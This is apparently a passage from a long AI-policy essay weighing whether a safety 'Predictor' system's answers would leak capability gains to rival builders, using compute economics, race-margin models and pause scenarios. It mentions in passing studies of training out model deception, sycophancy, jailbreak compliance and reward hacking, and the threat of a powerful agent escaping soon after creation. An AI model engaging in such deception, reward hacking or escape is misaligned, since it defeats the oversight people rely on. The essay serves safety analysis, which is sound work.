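In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a study in which AI agents did the safety research. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a safety test that the agents had never seen.

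The study measured effects on capability only to catch losses. Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method that lowered a score by less than about 11 to 13 points would usually pass.

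General knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten winning methods. Mathematics scores held steady or improved for seven, but fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Instruction-following got worse for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each of these drops could be chance on its own. If the results were independent coin tosses, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The ten runs shared five original models and the same questions, so the chance is higher than that, but a real loss still looks likely.

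The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described the methods as "preserving general capability", and a later version changed this to "largely preserving". Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", but added that unmeasured capabilities might have suffered.

The more important omission for spillover is that the study didn't examine whether its work could help other builders. Its most reusable product may be the research system, whose code Chen and colleagues have published. The system's loop of proposing, training and scoring doesn't depend on the tests being about safety, so a rival could plausibly replace them with programming tests. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. On the seven problems that the humans also tackled, the agents took an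 average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, although the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already used similar agents to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a problem with more obvious value to capability researchers. A good solution would help safety researchers supervise systems smarter than themselves, as well as any company that can't find people expert enough to grade its models' work.

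Cheaper safety training can benefit rivals too. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The retraining closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic estimates that this method was about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. If that holds up, more companies could afford to make their models behave well, and capable models would be cheaper to turn into products, as happened with RLHF.

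The study also shows how interpretability, which examines what happens inside neural networks, can inform training. In an earlier experiment, researchers copied a small model's internal activity on a neutral prompt into the same model while a user was pressuring it. The model's resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%, which suggested that it still had the right belief and that the pressure only changed what it said. The best human proposal for reducing deception used this diagnosis to choose a training method that teaches the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. The best automated method used the same basic idea. This diagnosis helped improve honesty, but developers could use a diagnosis of poor planning in the same way.

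All of this concerns problems that researchers can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that other alignment research involves tasks where neither people nor agents can reliably spot mistakes, so automated work could look convincing and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues also expect safety to improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get and some safety failures may only appear after an agent has worked for days.

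One proposal for avoiding some long experiments is to train one forecaster to predict whether a safety method will work before anyone tries it, and another to predict a model's likely failures from its training setup and abilities. These would be narrow versions of the Predictor. RLHF gave other companies one method, but a forecaster could help with every new method its users describe to it.

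## Whether rival builders lack ideas or computing power

A leaked design helps a rival only if the rival didn't already have the idea and has enough computing power to build it. Spillover will hardly change the race if rivals already have more promising ideas than they have the computing power to test, but a single answer could save them months if they have plenty of chips and few good ideas.

Building a new AI system takes three inputs:

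- insight, meaning knowledge of which designs are worth trying and why they work
- computing power ("compute") for experiments, which test those designs on a smaller scale
- compute for the final training run, which produces the finished system.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates training compute from experimental compute because they could limit progress in different ways. More training compute directly makes a model more capable. A shortage of experimental compute keeps researchers, whether human or AI, from testing their ideas.

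An accurate Predictor supplies insight, but it can also replace experiments. If it correctly predicts that a design will fail, nobody needs to train a small version to find out. In the earlier example with 1,000 designs, the list of unsafe ones cut a careless rival's average number of attempts from about 48 to 8, which saves computing power because every attempt uses chips. The Predictor's answers can't replace the final training run, however.

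Experiments probably use more compute than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, which here means any training that didn't directly shape a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. With that split, a Predictor that replaced every experiment could reduce compute use by at most a factor of ten. The actual reduction would be much smaller, since builders would still want to check a prediction before an expensive run.

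Builders can also move chips between experiments and final training runs. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 90 for experiments and 10 for the final run. If leaked answers let it skip half the experiments, it can move 45 units to the final run, which would then be 5.5 times as large. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4–5 a year since 2010, so this increase would equal slightly more than a year of growth. The Predictor can therefore leave a rival with more compute for its final run, even though it doesn't reduce the amount that run needs.

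### What ten times the insight would buy

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with a standard formula:

F = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*F* is research output, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is researchers' thinking, and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

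To apply this to spillover, we use *L* for insight, weight both inputs equally, and start with one unit of each. At σ = 0.5 the inner exponent is −1, so ten times the insight gives 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.8 times the output. The table compares this with other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Ten times the insight | Unlimited insight | Ten times the insight and twice the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
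| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit | 5.2 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a rival could never more than double its research output with ideas alone, which is the usual reason for thinking that leaks are fairly harmless when compute is short. The last column weakens this argument. If the leaked answers also replace a second set of experiments, output rises by a further 83% at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 21% at an elasticity of 2. Replacing experiments is therefore most valuable when ideas are a poor substitute for compute.

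The equal weights are just for illustration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If insight had a weight of one third and the elasticity were 1, ten times the insight would multiply output by 2.2 instead of 3.2.

### Estimates from company spending

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 between compute and scientists in its main model. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it for AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on changes in price. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy a lot more compute per researcher. The elasticity is the slope of this relationship:

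ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

*H* is the number of employees, *w* is their pay and *r* is the price of compute. The estimate from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Elasticities can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

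The two versions give different results because they imply opposite price changes. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would if compute could replace people. But models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments.

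Neither number is very reliable. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but the estimate falls from above 1 to below it, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell which side is right. They also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Assuming the wrong constant ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would. The second version is especially vulnerable to this problem because it effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

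The second version also has a term that matters a lot for a Predictor:

number of frontier experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

Here *x* measures how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably shows what would happen at full size, *x* is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as fixed, which it would be if, for example, AI were no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. A good Predictor would be better at this almost by definition. It would raise *x*, so a rival with the same chips could effectively run more experiments. Even if the second version is right about the past, compute might not limit a rival who had the Predictor's answers.

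Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies should randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

### Whether a head start would last

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and on the 16 points Claude models had gained since early 2025 (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

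The threshold determines whether a head start gained through spillover shrinks or grows. Suppose two builders have the same staff and chips, but one has just improved its algorithms with a leaked idea. Below the threshold, better AI can't fully offset the growing difficulty of further improvements, so the other builder gradually closes the gap. Above it, the leader improves faster because it is ahead, and the gap widens.

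The 9% figure is probably too high for the period it covers, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI models, two of them wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They listed shortages of data, experiments and training compute among the possible obstacles, but didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

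### What a year of new ideas is worth

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts this at a factor of 3 a year over the past decade and cites a higher estimate of about 6 for modern models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives by far the largest estimates. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model fell between 2023 and 2025, which is the most relevant measure for a rival trying to catch up.

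The table's last column shows how long ordinary progress would take to match a leaked idea that halves the compute needed. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to match the leaked idea | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5× | 21 months | Cunningham and colleagues |
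| Pre-training at the frontier | 2.5× | 9 months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 8 months | MIRI |
| Modern models across many benchmarks | 6× | 5 months | Genewein and colleagues |
| All stages of training, highest recent estimate | 10× | 4 months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–3 months | MIRI |

High estimates have opposite implications for spillover. They suggest that ideas can replace a lot of chips, but also that any one idea soon loses its value because others overtake it. MIRI's range probably overstates the contribution of ideas, since some of the newer models' benchmark gains may come from tuning to the benchmarks, and developers who are catching up can train on a leading model's outputs.

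According to Genewein and colleagues, most of this progress comes from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, which works out to about 4% each. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

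The average improvement in the contest therefore cost about $11,000 in labour to find. The same 4% improvement would save about $4 million on a $100 million training run, if it still worked at that size. A rival who knew in advance which ideas would fail could also skip most of the work.

A leak would be worth little if rivals could get the same ideas cheaply from their own AI agents. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version of the NanoGPT program. The models found some gains cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly stopped after the first few thousand dollars. Those agents still lacked the harder ideas, although newer models may get further.

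### The argument that compute binds

According to one view, rivals mostly lack chips, so leaked ideas don't help them much. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that AI breakthroughs have come mostly from simple methods that make good use of more compute, rather than from knowledge researchers built in by hand. More compute also lets researchers test more ideas, so the builder with the most chips tends to find the best ones anyway.

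Some ideas are also useless without enough chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, is the source of the table's two lowest figures, 1.5 for small models and 2.5 at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what this could mean:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose a small rival has *T* = 10 and a large one has *T* = 100, and both start with *A* = 10. Their capabilities, *A* × *T*, are 100 and 1,000. Then a leak gives both rivals access to algorithms with *A* = 100. The small rival stays at 100 because it doesn't have the compute to use them, while the large one rises to 10,000.

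But the pattern could reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies with rapidly growing supplies of chips had little reason to develop methods for small training runs. A builder with a fixed supply would have a strong reason to develop them. This makes access to the Predictor more dangerous than access to its published answers, because somebody who can query it can ask what works with 1,000 chips, while a leaked answer only gives a design that suited the safety team's questions.

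### The argument that ideas can replace chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the experiments that first introduced each of 36 pre-training innovations found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Limiting experiments to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have blocked only about half of these innovations. A limit of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would also have blocked only about half.

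The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. The experiments in the original 2017 paper ran on a single machine with eight chips. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 80,000 times as much compute. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

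Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out the failures and often the later full-scale tests. They therefore underestimate how much computing power the original researchers used. They may be closer to what a rival with leaked answers would need, since the answers would let the rival skip many of the failures.

Leaving aside innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this growth continues, a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, which would exclude many small groups but no major company.

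Ideas also spread quickly between companies. Barnett found that only 5 of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. The true share of borrowed ideas may be even higher, because companies tend to cite their own work.

The lag between closed models and open ones, whose trained weights anyone can download, is another sign of how fast capabilities spread. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

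The four-month estimate is generous to open models. It counts an open model as having caught up if it isn't significantly worse than the closed one. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI warns that open models do worse on private tests, and that companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models were about seven months behind.

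Some advances spread much faster than others. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although it didn't catch up completely. OpenAI hadn't published its method, but competitors could see that training models to reason at length worked. A favourable answer from the Predictor could give rivals similar evidence that a design works before anyone had built it.

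Open developers have also kept up while using far less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, according to Epoch AI's data. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150 and used roughly 11 times as much training compute, although its compute figure is speculative. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and scored higher with about a sixth of the compute.

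Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes this argument furthest. If AI systems could do all AI research and each improvement in software led to the next quickly enough, AI could become extremely powerful very fast without any new hardware. A leaked idea that started this process would be worth more than almost any number of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues don't think this kind of self-sustaining progress has begun.

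### Which rivals would gain

A well-funded laboratory would probably gain the most from a leaked design. It already has the chips for experiments and a large final run, so it could use the design immediately, and a small percentage saving would be worth millions of dollars. The argument that rivals are limited by computing power is weakest for such a laboratory, even if it wants more chips than it has. But its hundreds of researchers may already have had the idea, or may be a few months from finding it, which would limit the gain. An answer from the predictor that ruled out most of the laboratory's current experiments could still be valuable, because it would free the chips for something else.

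A state under chip controls is a mixed case. Barnett concludes that US-led controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough hardware for experiments. The controls do more to limit the final run and the number of copies of a finished agent the state can operate. Leaked ideas would partly offset these limits by reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability and by freeing chips used for experiments. In the example with 100 units of compute, the developer got a final run 5.5 times as large without buying more chips.

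Chip controls and secrecy support each other. A state with few chips gains less from each leaked design, especially if the design only works at large scale. But if the Predictor's answers leak regularly, each chip that gets past the controls becomes more useful. Restrictions on exporting knowledge or model weights would address a different part of the problem.

The argument that rival builders lack computing power applies well to small groups when a design requires training a frontier model from scratch. Ten people with eight chips can't afford a $100 million training run, even if they know the best way to do it. But many agent designs don't require a new model. They specify how to connect an existing model to tools, how to organise its memory, or how to retrain it for a particular task with little computing power. The automated safety researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues trained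 small models for about half an hour on one chip.

Somebody else has already paid for the final training run that designs like these depend on. A small group could download an open model and use a leaked answer to turn it into a more capable agent. The open model would be only four to six months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's figures.

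## When the answers help safety more than they help rivals

A leak that saves a rival four months may be worth accepting if the same answers save safety researchers a year, because it matters whether researchers learn how to make a dangerous agent safe before someone builds it.

### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed that people can make a technology less risky by changing when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to whole portfolios of technology in *Differential technology development*. They suggest delaying technologies that raise a risk and speeding up those that lower it, such as defences, safety features and safer substitutes.

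The order in which people invent technologies can matter a great deal, even if they eventually invent everything worth inventing. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of vaccines, which did not, for any strong reason, have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the strategy requires the ability to foresee what a technology will do and to change its timing. A Predictor would help with the forecasting. Spillover makes the timing harder to control, because each answer that speeds up safety work may also speed up development of the agents that the safety team wants to delay.

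### The safety range and the capability frontier

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes AI safety with two quantities. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. If the frontier is about to leave the range, the developer has to stop advancing it until safety research catches up. Carlsmith calls the ability to do this "capability restraint."

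Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race undermines much of safety research. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Similarly, the Predictor's verdict that a design is unsafe helps safety only if someone then refrains from building it, but a rival can use what the verdict reveals about capability either way.

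A commenter on Carlsmith's next essay, *AI for AI safety*, doubted that the safety range and the capability frontier are separate enough to be useful concepts, since most interventions affect both. Carlsmith agreed that they aren't independent, but still found it natural to think that risk rises with capability and that safety has to keep up. A model of spillover therefore needs an explicit link between the range and the frontier.

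### Measuring the race in months

In a simple model with invented numbers, safety researchers need 24 months to learn how to make a powerful agent safe, and a rival needs 18 months to build a dangerous one. The margin, which is the rival's time minus the safety researchers' time, is −6 months, so the safety work finishes six months too late. If a Predictor cuts the safety work to 12 months and nothing leaks to the rival, the margin becomes +6 months.

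If leaked answers make the rival *k* times as fast, the margin is:

margin = 18/*k* − 12

With the Predictor, the margin is positive, meaning safety arrives in time, as long as *k* is below 1.5. At 1.5 the rival saves 6 months, which reduces the margin to zero. Between 1.5 and 3, safety arrives late, but the margin is still better than the −6 months without a Predictor. At 3 the rival saves 12 months, as many as the safety team does, so the Predictor no longer reduces the delay.

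The size of *k* depends on how much leaks and how useful the leaked part is. Suppose the full set of answers would save this rival 10 months, and the leak gives it 40% of that benefit. The rival then saves 4 months and arrives in month 14, so *k* is about 1.3 and the margin is +2. The Predictor saves the safety team 12 months and the rival 4, for a net gain of 8 months.

*k* could be larger. By most of the earlier estimates, a single idea that halves the compute needed for training is equivalent to 4 to 9 months of ordinary progress, so leaking one such idea could use up the margin if it is new to the rival.

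Between the two thresholds, safety still arrives too late, but by less than it would have without the Predictor. The shorter delay helps if the dates are uncertain. The last column of the table assumes that the actual margin follows a bell curve centered on the calculated one, with a standard deviation of 8 months.

| Rival's speed-up | Rival arrives in month | Margin | Chance that safety comes first |
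|---|---|---|---|
| No Predictor | 18 | −6 | 23% |
| None (no leak) | 18 | +6 | 77% |
| 1.5× | 12 | 0 | 50% |
| 2× | 9 | −3 | 35% |
| 3× | 6 | −6 | 23% |

Both thresholds depend heavily on the starting numbers. If *R* is the rival's time, and *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the safety team's times without and with the Predictor, the lower threshold in the example is *R*/*S*₁ and the higher one is *R*/(*R* − *S*₀ + *S*₁). The next table changes one input at a time.

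| Inputs | Margin without Predictor | Margin with Predictor, no leak | Safety in time if speed-up is below | Better than no Predictor if speed-up is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −6 | +6 | 1.5× | 3× |
| Predictor only cuts safety work to 18 months | −6 | 0 | No room for a leak | 1.5× |
| Rival is 12 months away | −12 | 0 | No room for a leak | No limit |
| Rival is 36 months away | +12 | +24 | 3× | 1.5× |

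In the last row, the order of the thresholds is reversed. Safety would have arrived a year early without the Predictor, so a leak that doubles the rival's speed shrinks its lead, even though safety still comes first. A Predictor is therefore most attractive to people who think safety is already losing the race, while people who think there is plenty of time should tolerate much less leakage.

When there are several rivals, the margin depends on the fastest one that would build an unsafe agent. This may not be the rival that is fastest today, because a leak could help a slower rival more.

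### Choosing questions that favour safety

The controller can choose what to ask, which is one reason to expect a net gain. A team could begin with questions whose answers reveal little about which designs work, such as whether a test would catch an agent that hides its goals, and stop when the remaining answers would reveal too much. The safety team would then get most of its 12 months while the rival gained very little.

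*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a review of published safety papers, classified only 1.9% of the papers from 2025 as dependent on frontier models, down from 6.5% in 2023. If most safety research can use weaker models, many of the questions put to the predictor could be about weaker models too, and a rival at the frontier would learn less from the answers.

But the most influential papers were more often frontier-dependent, with a share of 7.3% among the top quarter by citations, adjusted for age, compared with 2.7% overall. The papers also cover only the questions researchers have managed to study so far. To find out whether a much stronger agent would be safe, someone eventually has to ask about one, and those answers are the most closely tied to capability. Careful selection of questions can delay the worst leaks, which is useful if the early answers are enough to make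 safety research much faster.

### Making safety cheaper

Leaks can also help safety if the leaked design is safe. A rival that copies it and keeps its limits in place finishes sooner, but its system isn't dangerous. The deadline in the model then depends on the next rival that won't use the safe design. If that rival is 24 months away, the margin without further leaks rises from +6 to +12 months.

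Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most companies would adopt a method that was both safe and competitive, and agreed with Rob Wiblin that this depends on the cost. Building a separate Predictor as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing bill, though Bengio expects a specialised guardrail to need less computing. He doesn't expect an agent built on the Predictor to cost much more to train than an ordinary one, and thinks it could be more capable because training would force it to reason in a structured way.

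A company that thinks only of its own interests will pay for safety when the extra cost is lower than the loss it expects to avoid:

extra cost < reduction in accident probability × cost of an accident to the company

Suppose an accident would cost a company $1 billion. A safe design that costs an extra $100 million is worth buying only if it reduces the probability of an accident by more than 10 percentage points. If the Predictor helps researchers find a safe design that costs only $5 million extra, the reduction needs to be more than only half a percentage point. Companies that don't think their agents are very dangerous can therefore still have reason to buy the cheaper design.

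The weakness of this argument is that the company counts only its own losses. An accident that costs the company $1 billion might cost everyone else $100 billion, and the company has no financial reason to count that larger loss unless courts or regulators make it pay. Rivals can also strip out limits that cost them money, so the safe design attracts them only if safety and performance are hard to separate or the limits cost almost nothing to keep.

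### What rivals' own research agents can do

Rivals might not gain much from the Predictor because they already use AI agents for research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

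But it isn't clear that such agents would soon find a leaked design on their own. Both companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic had its own models do the rating. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

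If agents can produce plenty of experiments but can't reliably tell which results are worth having, as that failure suggests, a Predictor that judges designs well would help a rival with thousands of agents more than a rival with none.

If rivals' agents make the leak less valuable, they also leave safety researchers less time. Suppose the agents cut the rival's time in the model from 18 months to 12. The margin would then be zero even with a Predictor and no leak. Safety researchers would still have a reason to use the Predictor, since they would be 12 months behind without it, but that doesn't justify being careless with the answers.

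### Capability works at once, but safety has to spread

A company can use a leaked design as soon as it has the chips, but a safety method protects the world only if every developer of dangerous agents uses it, or if the careful developers can defend everyone against the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that addressing most of the catastrophic risks they discuss requires coordinated action by several or all of the main players, and that laws and institutions take time to change.

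In the model, this adds a delay after the research is finished. If adoption takes another 6 months, safety is ready in month 18 instead of month 12, and the margin is zero even without a leak. The delay makes it harder for safety to be ready in time, but it would also occur without the Predictor, so it doesn't affect whether the Predictor helps or change the 3× threshold.

Some safety work doesn't need a rival's cooperation. Carlsmith counts using AI to find and fix weaknesses in the world's software as AI safety work, since it leaves a rogue agent fewer machines to break into. People only have to install the updates. Safety knowledge may also last longer than a lead in capability. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats it as a stock that keeps protecting later, stronger models, whereas other builders soon overtake most capability ideas. But Gan's results depend strongly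 on how well the knowledge carries over to those models, and nobody knows whether a method that works on today's agents will work on much stronger ones.

### Competition for profit

Companies will also tend to use whichever part of an answer makes money. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that taking excessive risks is "locally rational", because a company that prioritized safety would have to hold back dangerous models and could no longer compete. Suppose nine companies adopt a safe design and a tenth sells a cheaper version without the limits. If customers can't see the difference, the tenth company gains customers and can spend the extra revenue on its next model. Widespread adoption of the safe design would then end once a company noticed how much it could save by removing the limits.

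Regulation could remove this advantage, and Bengio thinks a proven safe method would make regulation much easier to pass. Governments worry that safety rules would stop their own companies while foreign ones carried on. That worry would be much weaker if companies could follow the rules and still build competitive agents. The Predictor's answers could therefore help even where the market alone wouldn't reward safety, but only in countries that pass and enforce such rules.

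### Less time at each level of capability

The margin also doesn't account for a drawback of speeding everyone up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Less safety work is then complete by the time AI reaches the dangerous level.

We can add this to the model by calculating how much of the safety work is finished when the rival arrives:

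| | Rival arrives in month | Safety work finished | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Predictor | 18 | 75% | −6 |
| Predictor, rival 2× as fast | 9 | 75% | −3 |
| Predictor, rival 2.5× as fast | 7.2 | 60% | −4.8 |

By this measure, the Predictor stops helping when the rival's speed-up exceeds 2×, because it only doubles the speed of the safety work. At 2.5×, the safety team would be less prepared when the rival arrived than it would have been without the Predictor, even though the time between the rival's arrival and the end of the safety work would be shorter.

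Which measure is better depends on when the harm happens. Gan separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of creating a stronger one. If most of the danger comes from use, a shorter gap is valuable and the 3× threshold is reasonable. If most of it comes from the first powerful agent escaping soon after its creation, the amount of safety work done by then is what matters, and a cautious controller should use 2×.

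Supporters of faster development reply that it also speeds up safety research by giving researchers stronger systems to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the main arguments for racing. The reply depends on most safety work needing better models, but the low share of frontier-dependent papers suggests that most current work doesn't. The Predictor also weakens the reply because it would already give safety researchers strong AI assistance without the need to build more powerful agents.

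### How a pause changes the sums

If all the leading developers agreed to pause capabilities work, the deadline would move back while safety research continued. In the table below, a pause freezes the rival's progress, and leaked answers speed up only the remaining 18 months of work.

| Length of pause | Margin without Predictor | Margin with Predictor, no leak | Safety in time if speed-up is below |
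|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | +6 | 1.5× |
| 6 months | 0 | +12 | 3× |
| 12 months | +6 | +18 | No limit |

A 12-month pause would give safety work enough time even without a Predictor. With one, safety work would still finish in time, however much the Predictor's answers also helped capabilities. The pause adds the same number of months to the margin with or without a Predictor, so it doesn't change the 3× threshold for whether the Predictor improves that margin. But it does make misjudging the spillover much less harmful.

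In a more detailed scenario, Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to calculate what a pause needs to achieve. Safety research has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. This takes at least 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety research. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and a regulator could delay it by another 12, because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. These 30 months can be enough only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

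Spillover would shorten the year that the rival needs to catch up. If leaked answers cut that to 6 months, the total would fall to 24 months, and the required productivity would rise to 72%. A Predictor that doubled the productivity of safety research would lower the requirement to 36%, even with the leak. These percentages are minimums, because developing the model also takes computing power. They depend on a number that nobody has measured, as Gan acknowledges.

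In Gan's scenario only the leader slows down, whereas the table assumes that the rival stops too. An agreement to stop together may be hard to keep if the answers leak. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities and few people want it, and tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. Frontier AI currently needs huge data centres, but many people want it. A leaked design that needs a tenth of the chips would make a secret project easier to hide. A rival could also spend the pause collecting the Predictor's answers, then start training the best design it had found as soon as the pause ended.

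A pause would probably be worth more once the Predictor was working. Six months of research would complete a quarter of the 24 months of safety work unaided, but half of it with the Predictor's help. Carlsmith argues similarly about AI in general that if people can hold back development only for a limited time, they gain most by doing so when AI is good enough to transform safety research but can't yet overpower humanity. He adds that an early pause could make a later one easier by giving countries practice at coordinating, and that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last second.

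## Checking the harm of an answer before releasing it

Screening each answer before release is one way to keep the safety benefit of a Predictor while giving less away to rivals. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues includes such a step, called the release check here, in which the Predictor forecasts how much harm an answer would do if released.

### How the check works

The designers first name a harmful event, *H*, in ordinary language and choose a threshold, α. For every query, the code around the Predictor then goes through these steps:

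1. Ask the Predictor for its answer, *q*.
2. Ask for the probability of *H* if the system releases *q*.
3. Ask for the probability of *H* if the system returns "noprediction" instead.
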